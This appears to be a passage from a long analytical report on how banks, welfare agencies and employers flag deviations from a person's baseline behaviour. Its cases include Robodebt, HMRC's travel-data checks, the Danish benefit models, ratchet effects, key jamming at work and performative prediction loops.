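These figures don't measure the rate of false alarms, because a report that nobody follows up may still describe a real crime. Germany's financial intelligence unit also argues that its information often helps investigations into other offenses, even when prosecutors drop the laundering case. Half of the Dutch transactions had no direct link to the Netherlands, which makes a low share less surprising.

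The Dutch figures do show that human judgment helps. About 60% of the reports came from fixed limits, such as a credit card payment above €15,000, and 40% came from an institution's suspicion. The reports based on suspicion accounted for about 87% of the transactions later declared suspicious, so they were about ten times as likely to be declared suspicious as those triggered by a fixed limit. However, about half of all the transactions declared suspicious involved people whom investigators already suspected, so the bank's report often added to a case instead of starting one.

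US authorities use suspicious-activity reports, but it is unclear what share they use. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025, and 11.7% of the investigations that the IRS's criminal division opened began with a bank filing, usually a suspicious-activity report. Neither figure shows how many reports were useful. About 20,000 reports, roughly 0.4% of the year's filings, named subjects in the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists, but many other agencies also use the data.

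The Cato Institute (2026) criticizes FinCEN for advertising "Effectiveness +90%" based on a survey that asked users whether they valued the data. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* reports that government auditors found that FinCEN receives limited data on how law enforcement uses suspicious activity reports (SARs). The auditors did measure use of the separate reports banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. Agencies accessed about 5.4% of those in FinCEN's system between 2014 and 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

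Banks file many suspicious activity reports because the law protects them from liability to the customer for filing, while regulators can punish them for failing to file. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, which includes the filing requirement. A cautious bank will therefore report many doubtful cases, including conduct that a lawyer in Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* calls "unusual but otherwise lawful". Banks do this even though each report took 21.41 hours on average in a bank survey cited by Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*, ten times FinCEN's estimate. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to produce more reports, but not necessarily better ones.

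Regulators have started to reduce this pressure. FinCEN (2025) and the banking agencies said in October that cash transactions near $10,000 aren't enough on their own to require a report, and that banks needn't document a decision not to file. FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule in April under which, if a bank has properly set up its program, regulators could take certain actions only for the most serious failures. The Federal Reserve proposed matching changes in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). But the April proposal doesn't revise the reporting requirements, as K2 Integrity points out, so the "reasonable explanation" clause remains.

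### From a flag to a frozen account

In 2020 Bank of America was paying unemployment benefits for several US states through prepaid debit cards. Thieves stole from many of the cards, and cardholders called the bank to get their money back. Normally, the bank would have investigated each claim.

That autumn the bank began using an automated filter instead. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, the filter used a simple set of flags to identify claims that might be fraudulent. When it flagged a claim, the bank could deny the claim and freeze the cardholder's account without a reasonable investigation. Someone who called to report that a thief had taken part of her benefits could therefore lose access to the rest. The bank also made it hard to get an account unfrozen, and some people struggled for months to reach anyone who could help.

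The cardholder had reported a theft, but the bank in effect treated the flag as an offence and her as the suspect. In July 2022 the CFPB and another regulator fined Bank of America $225 million and ordered it to compensate cardholders. The flags may not have compared people with their own past behavior, but a filter that does could cause the same harm if nobody checked its results.

In December 2022 the CFPB found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers couldn't use any of their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average.

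Freezes like these can harm an innocent customer more than the fraud would have. Banks generally have to refund most of what a thief takes with a stolen card, but someone with no other savings who loses access to an account for two weeks may miss a rent payment. A customer with a second account may barely notice the freeze. Comparing the total value of fraud prevented with the number of mistaken freezes therefore misses much of the harm.

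### Closures and who faces them

A bank doesn't have to close an account after filing a suspicious-activity report, because FinCEN left that decision to banks in 1996. However, the examiners' manual calls for procedures on when to close an account after repeated reports, and it describes repeat filing as a reminder to consider ending the relationship. An innocent customer whose business keeps producing the same unexplained pattern could therefore lose the account because of repeated reports, even if no investigator ever found anything wrong. The October 2025 guidance may help a little by confirming that banks needn't conduct a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued.

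There is no public count of US accounts closed for this reason. In Britain, closures over concerns about financial crime rose from about 45,000 in 2016–17 to more than 343,000 in 2021–22, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. Its figures don't show how many of those customers had done anything wrong.

There is also little good data on who the innocent customers are. The European Banking Authority warned in 2022 that banks' efforts to avoid risky customers were affecting refugees and charities, and the US Treasury raised similar concerns in 2023 about charities working abroad and small money-transfer companies. Small cash businesses are clearly at risk of being flagged too. The examiners' manual suggests looking for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, because people avoiding the cash report often stay just under the limit. A restaurant that takes $9,000 in cash each weekend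 would fit that pattern without trying to avoid the report. A recent immigrant may have too little history for a useful personal baseline, so the bank has to rely more on what it expects of similar customers.

After an executive order on "fair banking" in August 2025, three US banking regulators adopted final rules in 2026 that bar the regulators themselves from pressing banks to drop customers over political or religious views, or solely over lawful but politically disfavored business. The rules don't stop a bank from closing Petra's account because it can't explain a transfer. FinCEN also proposed new rules on customer due diligence in November 2026, which the FDIC (2026) says would give banks more flexibility to concentrate on the greatest threats. Banks use what they learn through due diligence to decide what to expect of a customer.

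Britain goes further, generally requiring a payment company to give 90 days' notice and a sufficiently detailed explanation before ending an open-ended contract made since April 28, 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime. The EU gives legal residents a right to a basic account, which a bank can close only on listed grounds, such as deliberate use for illegal purposes. Unusual activity isn't one of those grounds, but a bank may have to end the relationship if it can't complete its anti-money-laundering checks, so a customer who can't document an innocent explanation could lose even a basic account.

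## What happens when a welfare agency treats an irregular life as fraud?

A person whose benefit stops often has no other income, whereas a bank customer whose account is frozen may have another account. She probably claimed the benefit because her life had changed, for instance because she lost her job or fell ill, so a welfare agency that expects a steady pattern will find many people who don't fit it.

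The best-documented case is Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits.

### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers reported earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

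Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and spends the second half on benefit with no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

She truthfully told the department that she earned nothing while on benefit. Averaging makes it look as though she hid A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, or A$13,000 in all. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software will calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty brings the calculated debt to A$6,435.

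Averaging can also create a debt for someone who was on benefit the whole time. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and over ten fortnights she earns A$3,000 in one and nothing in the others. Under the same rule, she loses the whole A$500 payment for the fortnight with earnings. If her income is spread evenly, it comes to A$300 a fortnight, which would reduce each of the ten payments by A$100, or A$1,000 in total. She seems to owe the A$500 difference, even though she declared everything correctly.

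The even income is an imputed baseline, because nobody had observed it. Legal submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid described the resulting debt as "a predictive and speculative judgment" based on an arbitrary period.

Income averaging was also a poor predictor of what people earned each fortnight. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analyzed government data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, and summarized the results in The Conversation article *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among people who had earnings as well as a benefit, income was stable over the financial year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% of parents. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less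 than their average.

Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year and then stopped to study. The department averaged her wages over all twelve months, although she had claimed a student benefit only for the second six.

### Who had to prove what

For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax records with claimants' declarations and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the claimant, and asked employers for details if the two figures still didn't match. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notifications a week.

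According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department now expected recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't disprove the employer's figure, the software averaged it and raised a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand payslips and bank statements itself.

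The presumption was hard to rebut. The reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Answering honestly could also make things worse. The department showed people the employer's name and their total earnings and asked them to confirm both. Many did, because the total was correct. Nobody warned them that the software would spread that total over the whole period, including months when they hadn't worked.

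Many others never replied. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would raise most debts without hearing from the person. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

A government lawyer argued in 2017 that the department could use averaging as a last resort, after giving a person the chance to supply better information. The argument has some merit, since an agency can't leave a case open forever because a claimant won't answer. But a failure to answer isn't evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight, and many of the people who didn't answer had moved house since they last claimed. If the department needed the fortnightly figures, it could have asked the employer.

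The penalty was even harder to defend. The department could lawfully charge it only if someone had failed to report a change in income, and the Commission found no sign that anyone had considered whether they had. The department seems to have treated a debt produced by averaging as sufficient grounds, in effect making an uneven income an offence.

### Findings, refunds and settlements

The Commission concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The law required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income, and officials had known from the start that this was a problem for the scheme. In 2014, in-house lawyers at the department responsible for social policy had warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation. Tribunal members later canceled individual debts because an average couldn't prove that a debt existed. The Department of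 Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised that averages alone couldn't establish a debt. The government settled Amato's case and stopped relying solely on averaging that November. It then withdrew debts totaling A$1.751 billion and refunded the A$746 million it had recovered from about 381,000 people. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* gives slightly higher figures for both amounts.

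A first class action ended with about A$112 million in compensation, which the government paid in 2022. The claimants appealed after the Commission uncovered more evidence, and the Federal Court approved a second settlement on June 23, 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government will pay another A$475 million. The broadcaster SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share, which works out at A$3,800 each on average. Those who chose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, but individually assessed payments won't start until mid-2028.

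The refunds and the two settlements add up to about A$1.3 billion. In 2015 the government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Earnings are hard to declare correctly when a pay period doesn't match the benefit fortnight, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) accepts that some people really were overpaid. It doubts that many of the overpayments were large enough to justify pursuing people years later. It recommends restoring a six-year limit on recovering such debts, which would at least restrict how far back anyone has to reconstruct their income.

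### Britain's travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can go on paying for years after the family has emigrated.

In 2024 HMRC tried using airline data to find these families. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office identified those who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. The limit was the same for everyone, regardless of how often they usually traveled.

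The Home Office warned that its data couldn't establish where someone lived. The data came mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so it included people who never boarded. In the trial, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records first and removed anyone still working in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and found 61% of them ineligible.

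When HMRC expanded the checks in August 2025, those experienced staff weren't available, so it used temporary staff. It decided the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 families. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family had turned back at the departure gate because their child had a seizure. Others had flown out and come home by ferry, or had flown from Northern Ireland and returned through Dublin and across the land border.

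| Outcome by April 2026 | Families | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

If HMRC had done the payroll check first, it would have suspended about 18,500 families instead of 23,794, and nearly half would have been ineligible.

Neither main figure is exact. After the problems emerged, HMRC allowed people to confirm their eligibility by phone, which may have let some ineligible claimants through. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so the 9,010 may include some who were eligible.

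Even so, a signal that is right 38% of the time is very good for fraud detection. US banks report only about 4% of their alerts as suspicious. HMRC puts the savings from these cases at £60 million. Most of the harm came from HMRC suspending payments before asking any questions. A family with two children receives about £45 a week, so an eight-week suspension would leave them £360 short until HMRC paid it back. About 1,000 eligible families were still waiting for a decision at the end of December.

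Proving eligibility was a burden too. For recorded trips to most European countries, families received a 14-page form with 73 questions. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face only a "small additional administrational burden".

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, with the payroll check first again, and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. The 12-week limit hasn't changed, but HMRC now questions claimants who cross it and gives them a month to reply before suspending payments.

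Privacy International's *HMRC 'function creep' means spying on your travel plans to block benefits* (2025) objects to any use of travel data to check benefit claims, however good the checks are, because governments began collecting the data for security after the September 11 attacks. A family with nothing to hide from border security may still not expect a canceled holiday to affect its child benefit.

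### Britain's bank-data checks

Under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other British benefits, can also require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the rules for them. The main one is Universal Credit, which a household generally can't receive if it has more than £16,000 in savings. The law also covers Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance, but not the state pension.

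These are again fixed limits, so a bank doesn't have to judge whether a claimant is behaving unusually, the way it does under its own rules on suspicious transactions. The bank passes on details that identify the account and the rule it seems to break, but not the claimant's purchases. The government planned to introduce the checks gradually from 2026, starting with a small number of banks.

A savings limit is easier to check than whether someone has emigrated, but an account balance can still be misleading. Some of the money may belong to a relative, or may be compensation that officials must ignore under the benefit rules. Ministers have said that a match won't be treated as proof of fraud and that a person will make any decision about the benefit. HMRC gave a similar assurance about child benefit, where staff rather than software suspended every payment. Who makes the decision matters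 less than whether the department asks about the money before it stops paying.

Critics such as Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, object that banks have to search the accounts of people nobody suspects. Supporters can reply that claimants already have to declare their savings, and that banks pass on very little information. Both sides are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether applying for a benefit should mean accepting a continuing search that other account holders don't face.

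### Denmark's unusual households

Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays most Danish benefits, uses a peer baseline that compares claimants' households with other households. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes models that look for "statistical outliers", meaning claimants with unusual living arrangements. The models use information such as who lives together, household size and how often people move.

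Some Danish benefits pay more to single people, so the agency has a legitimate reason to check whether a claimant lives alone. It uses a model called "Really Single" to predict this. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, one of the model's inputs is "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns. Amnesty says the law doesn't clearly define these terms. Three generations sharing a flat or a disabled person living with a carer might count as atypical, though neither arrangement makes anyone ineligible.

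Another model, "Model Abroad", estimates the strength of a claimant's ties to other countries. It defines medium and high strength relative to other claimants. The agency uses the results to prioritize checking people with medium or high-strength ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty considers this direct discrimination on grounds including nationality and ethnicity.

In both models, a deviation is officially only a clue, but the investigation it leads to is itself a burden. One person told Amnesty that it was like "sitting at the end of the gun".

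The agency denies that it scores people's social behavior, a practice the EU's AI Act restricts. It says its checks have a clear purpose, are proportionate, comply with Danish and EU law, and help to pay people the right amount. That may be true, but it gave Amnesty only redacted documents on a few models and refused to provide data for testing them for bias. Amnesty therefore bases its argument on the models' design and doesn't show how many eligible people in each group they flagged.

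### A Dutch water meter

In the Netherlands, how much a single person receives can depend on where and with whom they live, and municipalities sometimes use utility records to check whether a claimant lives at the registered address. In *ECLI:NL:CRVB:2022:806* (2022), the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the country's highest court for social security, repeated that water use of 7 cubic meters a year or less is extremely low for a household of any size. Water use that low justifies presuming that nobody lives at the address, and the claimant then has to make a plausible case to the contrary.

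The case concerned a man in Apeldoorn who had used about 3 cubic meters. The municipality withdrew his benefit and demanded €18,888 for the previous 16 months. He said that he washed with a pan of boiled water and didn't run a normal household.

The limit isn't arbitrary, since seven cubic meters a year is only 19 liters a day. He used about 8 liters a day, roughly one flush of a toilet. The municipality had other evidence. Inspectors found almost no food in the house and several appliances unplugged, he often stayed with former partners, and he had used his bank card in other towns. The court rejected his appeal.

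Later events make the limit look less reliable. The municipality granted him a benefit at the same address from November 2018, after an inspector found the washing machine connected and water use rising. According to his later bills, he used 11 cubic meters in the year from March 2019 but only 6 in the next, which is below the limit again. The court said the later benefit concerned a different period and partly different circumstances. That is a fair legal answer, but the bills suggest that this man could live somewhere and use very little water.

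Poverty can have the same effect. *Waterarmoede in Nederland* (van Aalderen, Brouwer and Salmon, 2021) defines water poverty to include people who cut their water use, sometimes drastically, to pay the bill, and finds that it affects a small share of Dutch customers. But people on the lowest incomes are presumably more likely to be affected, and they are the people whose meters a municipality has reason to read.

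### Why claimants deviate more often

Benefits exist largely for people whose circumstances have changed, so the population that agencies monitor is unusually unsettled. About 783,000 Australians were receiving the main unemployment benefit at the start of the 2015–16 financial year. Another 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left. For most of these recipients, any average over the year would include time both on and off the benefit.

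The work available to claimants is often irregular too. In 2014, nearly 40% of Australian casual workers didn't work the same hours each week, and 53% had pay that varied between pay periods. Whiteford notes that the government had changed the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual jobs. Robodebt then penalized some of them for the irregular earnings such jobs produce.

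Sometimes the agency's own calendar makes a regular income look irregular. Universal Credit counts income in monthly periods. When a weekend or holiday moved a payday that fell near the end of a period, some workers received two wages in one period and none in the next, and the system treated their income as having doubled. In *Johnson* (2020), a case brought by four single mothers with regular salaries, the Court of Appeal held that it was irrational for the government not to have fixed this.

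Illness and separation cause similar problems. Someone in hospital uses no water at home. A separating couple may spend months moving between two addresses and may not know exactly when the relationship ended.

There is less evidence on which groups agencies flag most. According to Amnesty, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports found discrimination by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood in a model that Rotterdam used between 2017 and 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. In Britain, an internal government assessment released in 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in software that flags requests for Universal Credit advances. The government considered the system reasonable because staff made the final decisions.

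Comparing how often a system flags eligible people in two groups is a better test of fairness than comparing how often it flags each group overall, because the groups may have different rates of overpayment. When HMRC restarted its checks, it excluded all claimants in Northern Ireland. In 2026 it made a related comparison and found that those who traveled to places other than Ireland were ineligible about as often as claimants elsewhere in the UK, and it began checking them again. It still excludes those who travel to Ireland, because their travel data is too unreliable.

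### The same signal as a sign of need

A missed bill or a sudden drop in electricity use can also mean that someone needs help. South Korea has built a national system on that assumption. In February 2014, a mother and her two adult daughters in Seoul, who weren't receiving any benefits, died by suicide. They left their last rent and utility payments with a note of apology. Since the end of 2015, the government has combined records such as unpaid health insurance premiums, power cuts for non-payment and overdue loans, and used a statistical model to identify households that may be in crisis. Every two months, local welfare officers receive a new list of people to phone or visit.

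By the government's count, the system identified about 1.3 million people in 2021, and roughly half received some kind of help. Much of that help was charity or a short-term service, and relatively few people gained the country's main poverty benefit. We can't tell from these figures how many would have found help anyway. But a false alarm usually means only one unnecessary phone call to a family, so the system can be wrong half the time without doing much damage. If Robodebt had been wrong that often, about 190,000 of the 381,000 people it took money from would have owed nothing.

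A bank uses the same reasoning when it sets a threshold for blocking payments, accepting weaker evidence when a false alarm would do less harm. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agency chooses to respond. A record of three missed premiums does not determine whether an official should offer the person a grant or open a fraud case.

Since 2021, Dutch landlords, health insurers, and energy and water companies have had to report certain arrears to the municipality, which must then offer help with debts. A claimant who can't pay the water bill may therefore get an offer of help, but the same municipality may investigate a claimant for fraud if they stop using water so that they can pay the bill.

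South Korea's national power company and SK Telecom developed a service that learns the usual electricity and phone use of people living alone and alerts a welfare officer if it changes sharply. The officer treats the change as a reason to check whether the person has had a fall.

These systems still miss people. In August 2022, another mother and two daughters were found dead in Suwon, south of Seoul. They had not paid health insurance premiums for 16 months, and officials had received their names. But the family had moved without registering their new address, so the official who visited the old one didn't find them. The mismatch between their registered and actual addresses, which kept help from reaching them, would have been grounds for suspicion in a fraud system.

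The government responded by adding more types of data and seeking access to phone numbers held by telecoms companies. This intrudes on privacy, because to find people who haven't asked for help, officials have to look through records of the debts and illnesses of many who don't need it and never agreed to the search.

People also don't always welcome help. In 2018 the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe tested a model that combined more than 200 indicators, including unemployment and health data, to find children who might be vulnerable. It ended the project in 2019 after a public backlash over privacy. A parent might welcome a phone call about an unpaid bill but fear one from an office with the power to take a child into care. If the same office also investigates benefit fraud, parents have a reason to hide the missed appointments and money troubles that the system is meant to detect.

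## How do people change once their baseline is enforced?

Workers and customers can change their behavior once their past behavior limits what they may do next, just as a parent may hide missed appointments from the municipality because of what officials might do with the record. They may hold back effort, fake activity, avoid unusual but permitted acts, or change so slowly that the baseline moves with them. Economists have studied held-back effort the longest.

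### The ratchet effect

The ratchet effect occurs when people hold back effort because good results today would raise their target tomorrow. Suppose a packer must pack at least 100 crates this month and earns €5 for each crate above the minimum. Whatever she packs this month becomes next month's minimum, and she plans to leave at the end of next month. She could pack 120 crates in either month. If she does so in both, she earns a €100 bonus this month and none the next. If she packs only 100 this month and 120 the next, she earns the same €100 for packing 20 fewer crates.

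| | Month 1 output | Month 1 bonus | Month 2 minimum | Month 2 output | Month 2 bonus | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed throughout | 120 | €100 | 120 | 120 | €0 | €100 |
| Holding back at first | 100 | €0 | 100 | 120 | €100 | €100 |

She earns the same either way, but holding back saves her from packing 20 crates. It also spares her a month in which the minimum is 120.

More generally, let *b* be the bonus per crate, *λ* the share of any extra output that the employer adds to the next target, and *δ* the value she places today on a euro earned next month. An extra crate this month is then worth

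*b*(1 − *δλ*)

The crate is worth nothing to her when *λ* and *δ* both equal 1. If the employer adds only half of her extra output to the target, it is worth €2.50. Under a rolling baseline, each day has a small *λ* but affects many later targets.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called setting targets this way "an almost universal feature of economic planning" and modeled how an enterprise weighs current rewards against harder future targets. Later models focused on what each side knows. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983), a central planner knows less than a firm about what the firm can produce. Similarly, an employer often has to learn how hard a job is by watching people do it, and workers who expect it to use that knowledge against them have a reason to hide how hard the job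 is. If the employer could credibly promise to leave the minimum at 100, the packer would have no reason to hold back.

Competition can also weaken the effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) tested this in a laboratory, with participants playing firms and workers over two periods. Only the workers knew their ability at first, but firms could learn about it from the first period and use it to set terms for the second. Able workers often hid their ability when each was tied to one firm. They almost stopped doing so when firms competed for workers in the second period, or when workers competed for jobs. A rival firm will pay for proven ability, so a worker gains by showing it. When jobs are scarce, a worker who has hidden her ability may have little chance to profit from it later.

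### Do real workers hold back?

Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, ran an experiment in a Canadian tree-planting company without telling the planters. The company normally inspects the land and fixes a rate per tree. On two blocks, the manager instead said he hadn't had time to inspect. Planters would start at 16 cents a tree, and he would raise the rate, backdated to the first day, if they planted less than on a similar block. The land was in fact equally easy to plant, so the planters had a reason to make it look harder by planting fewer trees.

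On the smaller block, where the planters expected to work for about a week, output fell by 15% after adjusting for weather. On the larger block, where a higher rate would last longer, average output fell 32%, from 1,821 trees a day to 1,245, and the adjusted estimate was close to 40%. Even after the rate on that block rose to 20 cents, they planted less than they had on the comparison block. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may not have wanted to reveal that they had been holding back.

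This is strong evidence that people can distort the record an employer uses to set terms. But the crews were small, with 8 and 15 planters, and no planter had a target based on their own past. The manager compared the crews with their average output on other land.

The best test of a personal baseline found almost no ratchet effect. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, studied 1,294 new workers at a warehouse that paid bonuses for speed relative to a target. The company told a randomly chosen group that half of their target in weeks 7 to 9 would come from their own speed in weeks 4 to 6, and half from the average speed of experienced colleagues. Abeler and colleagues calculated that fully rational workers would slow down by at least 5.5% to keep their later targets low. The group slowed down by 0.1%, indistinguishable from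 zero. A ten-month trial with another 1,447 workers, whose targets depended on their group's speed, found a drop of only 1%.

The workers did care about money, since introducing bonuses with fixed targets had raised output by about 12.5%. More likely, few of them realized that working fast now would cost them later. In an online version of the task, only 19% of workers mentioned this cost when describing the best strategy. When Abeler and colleagues simplified the scheme, 44% mentioned it, and workers held back more.

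The tree planters had a much simpler calculation and could discuss it with each other. Employees who don't know their averages or the threshold can hardly calculate how much to hold back, so they are more likely to respond to a security baseline by being cautious in general.

Employees also have less reason to hold back if their employer makes only limited use of good results when setting targets. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) used nine annual surveys of senior managers and found that companies raised targets after a good year, but that the managers then considered their targets easier than before. Raising a manager's target doesn't penalize good performance if the manager's prospects have improved by more than the target rose.

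### Faked activity

Some people fake the activity being monitored without changing how they work. Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in May 2024 after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to look busy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024).

Several British police forces have found similar cases, which they call "key jamming". A former Durham detective held down a key while working from home and spent 45 of his 85 logged-in hours pretending to work, according to HR Grapevine's *'Tactics to deceive'* (2025). About Manchester's *Four GMP workers sacked over working from home scam* reports that 28 Greater Manchester Police officers, staff and contractors received misconduct papers. Four had lost their jobs and two had resigned by the time of the report. Greater Manchester Police's *Freedom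 of Information Request Reference No* (2026) states that the force dismissed nobody for this before 2025, though it may not have checked for key jamming before then.

Unusual data exposed some of these people. An Avon and Somerset sergeant used a picture frame to weigh down her keys, and her very high keystroke count prompted the investigation, according to Police Professional's *'Deceitful' officer dismissed for pretending to work* (2026). Anomaly detection succeeded here, but it probably works best against crude fakes, because someone who types nonsense at a normal speed would produce a normal count.

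These cases show how activity data can become misleading when people know that others may treat it as a measure of work, but they don't show how common faking is or that monitoring caused it. Suppose ten colleagues each show four active hours a day, and two of them start faking eight. The group's average rises to 4.8 hours, and an employee who has changed nothing is now 17% below it.

### Caution and slow drift

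An honest employee may stop doing permitted things that look odd. Suppose Petra values working from her sister's house at €20 and avoiding a warning at €500. If she thinks working there carries a 5% chance of a warning, the expected cost is €25, so she stays at home. If the threshold is secret, she has to guess the chance, and a nervous person will guess high.

Researchers call it a chilling effect when people avoid permitted activities because they might be monitored. The best-known evidence concerns government surveillance. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. Some of the fall may reflect changing interest in the news, and readers were not responding to a baseline built from their own past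 habits. Comparable evidence from workplaces is hard to collect because logs don't show which files people decided not to open.

People who understand a rolling baseline can instead change their habits slowly enough to avoid an alert, as in the earlier example of opening one more file each day. Attackers can do the same. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) simulated what they called a "boiling frog" attack, in which intruders gradually added traffic to a network over several weeks so that a regularly retrained detector came to accept it. This kind of monitoring is hardest on people who change suddenly for an honest reason and don't know how the baseline updates.

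### How a baseline narrows

Caution can also feed back into the baseline. Suppose Petra's employer recalculates her limit each month from the previous month's log and warns her whenever she exceeds her average by more than four standard deviations. She can't always predict how many files a day will require, so she keeps well below the limit by spreading large jobs over several days. Her average stays at 40, but her standard deviation *s* changes each month according to

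*s*(next month) = 2 + 0.6 × *s*(this month)

Of the two invented numbers, 2 is the variation her work requires, and 0.6 is how closely she adapts to the range the system allows.

| Month | Standard deviation in the baseline | Limit | Would a day with 65 files trigger an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80 | No |
| 2 | 8 | 72 | No |
| 3 | 6.8 | about 67 | No |
| 4 | 6.1 | about 64 | Yes |
| 5 | 5.6 | about 63 | Yes |
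| Eventually | 5 | 60 | Yes |

By the fourth month, Petra can get a warning for a day that would have been unremarkable in the first, even though the employer still uses a threshold of four standard deviations.

The loop depends on people keeping a margin between their behavior and the limits. If Petra's counts followed a bell curve and she avoided only the days that would cross a limit, a threshold of four standard deviations would have almost no effect. At two standard deviations, with limits on both sides, avoiding those days would eventually shrink her standard deviation from 10 to about 7.3. With a threshold below about 1.7, her standard deviation would keep shrinking toward zero. No published study seems to have measured this loop in a real workplace.

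The theory of performative prediction explains when such a loop settles. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model stable if retraining it on the behavior it produced gives the same model. In the table, that happens at a standard deviation of 5, because 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.

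They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* measures how much behavior changes when the model changes. Retraining minimizes an error whose curvature around the best fit is at least *γ* and whose slope changes at a rate of at most *β* as the model or the data change. For a baseline fitted by ordinary squared error, *γ*/*β* is 1. Petra's *ε* is 0.6, so the gap between her standard deviation and 5 shrinks by 40% each month.

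If people react more strongly than that, the loop is not guaranteed to settle, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen in an office if a tight limit made everyone postpone large jobs. The backlog would widen the next baseline, which would let people clear the postponed work, and the following month's limit would be tight again.

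A loop can settle on a bad outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the model with the highest average error on the behavior it produces. Petra's final baseline, by contrast, predicts her behavior very well, but partly because she has given up useful flexibility. Since she now triggers few alerts, her employer may conclude that the system is working.

### What the log is evidence of

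Suppose an employer starts issuing warnings for sign-ins from abroad, and a year later the log shows no such sign-ins. The employer can't tell from the log whether staff think working abroad is wrong, don't want to do it, or only want to avoid a warning.

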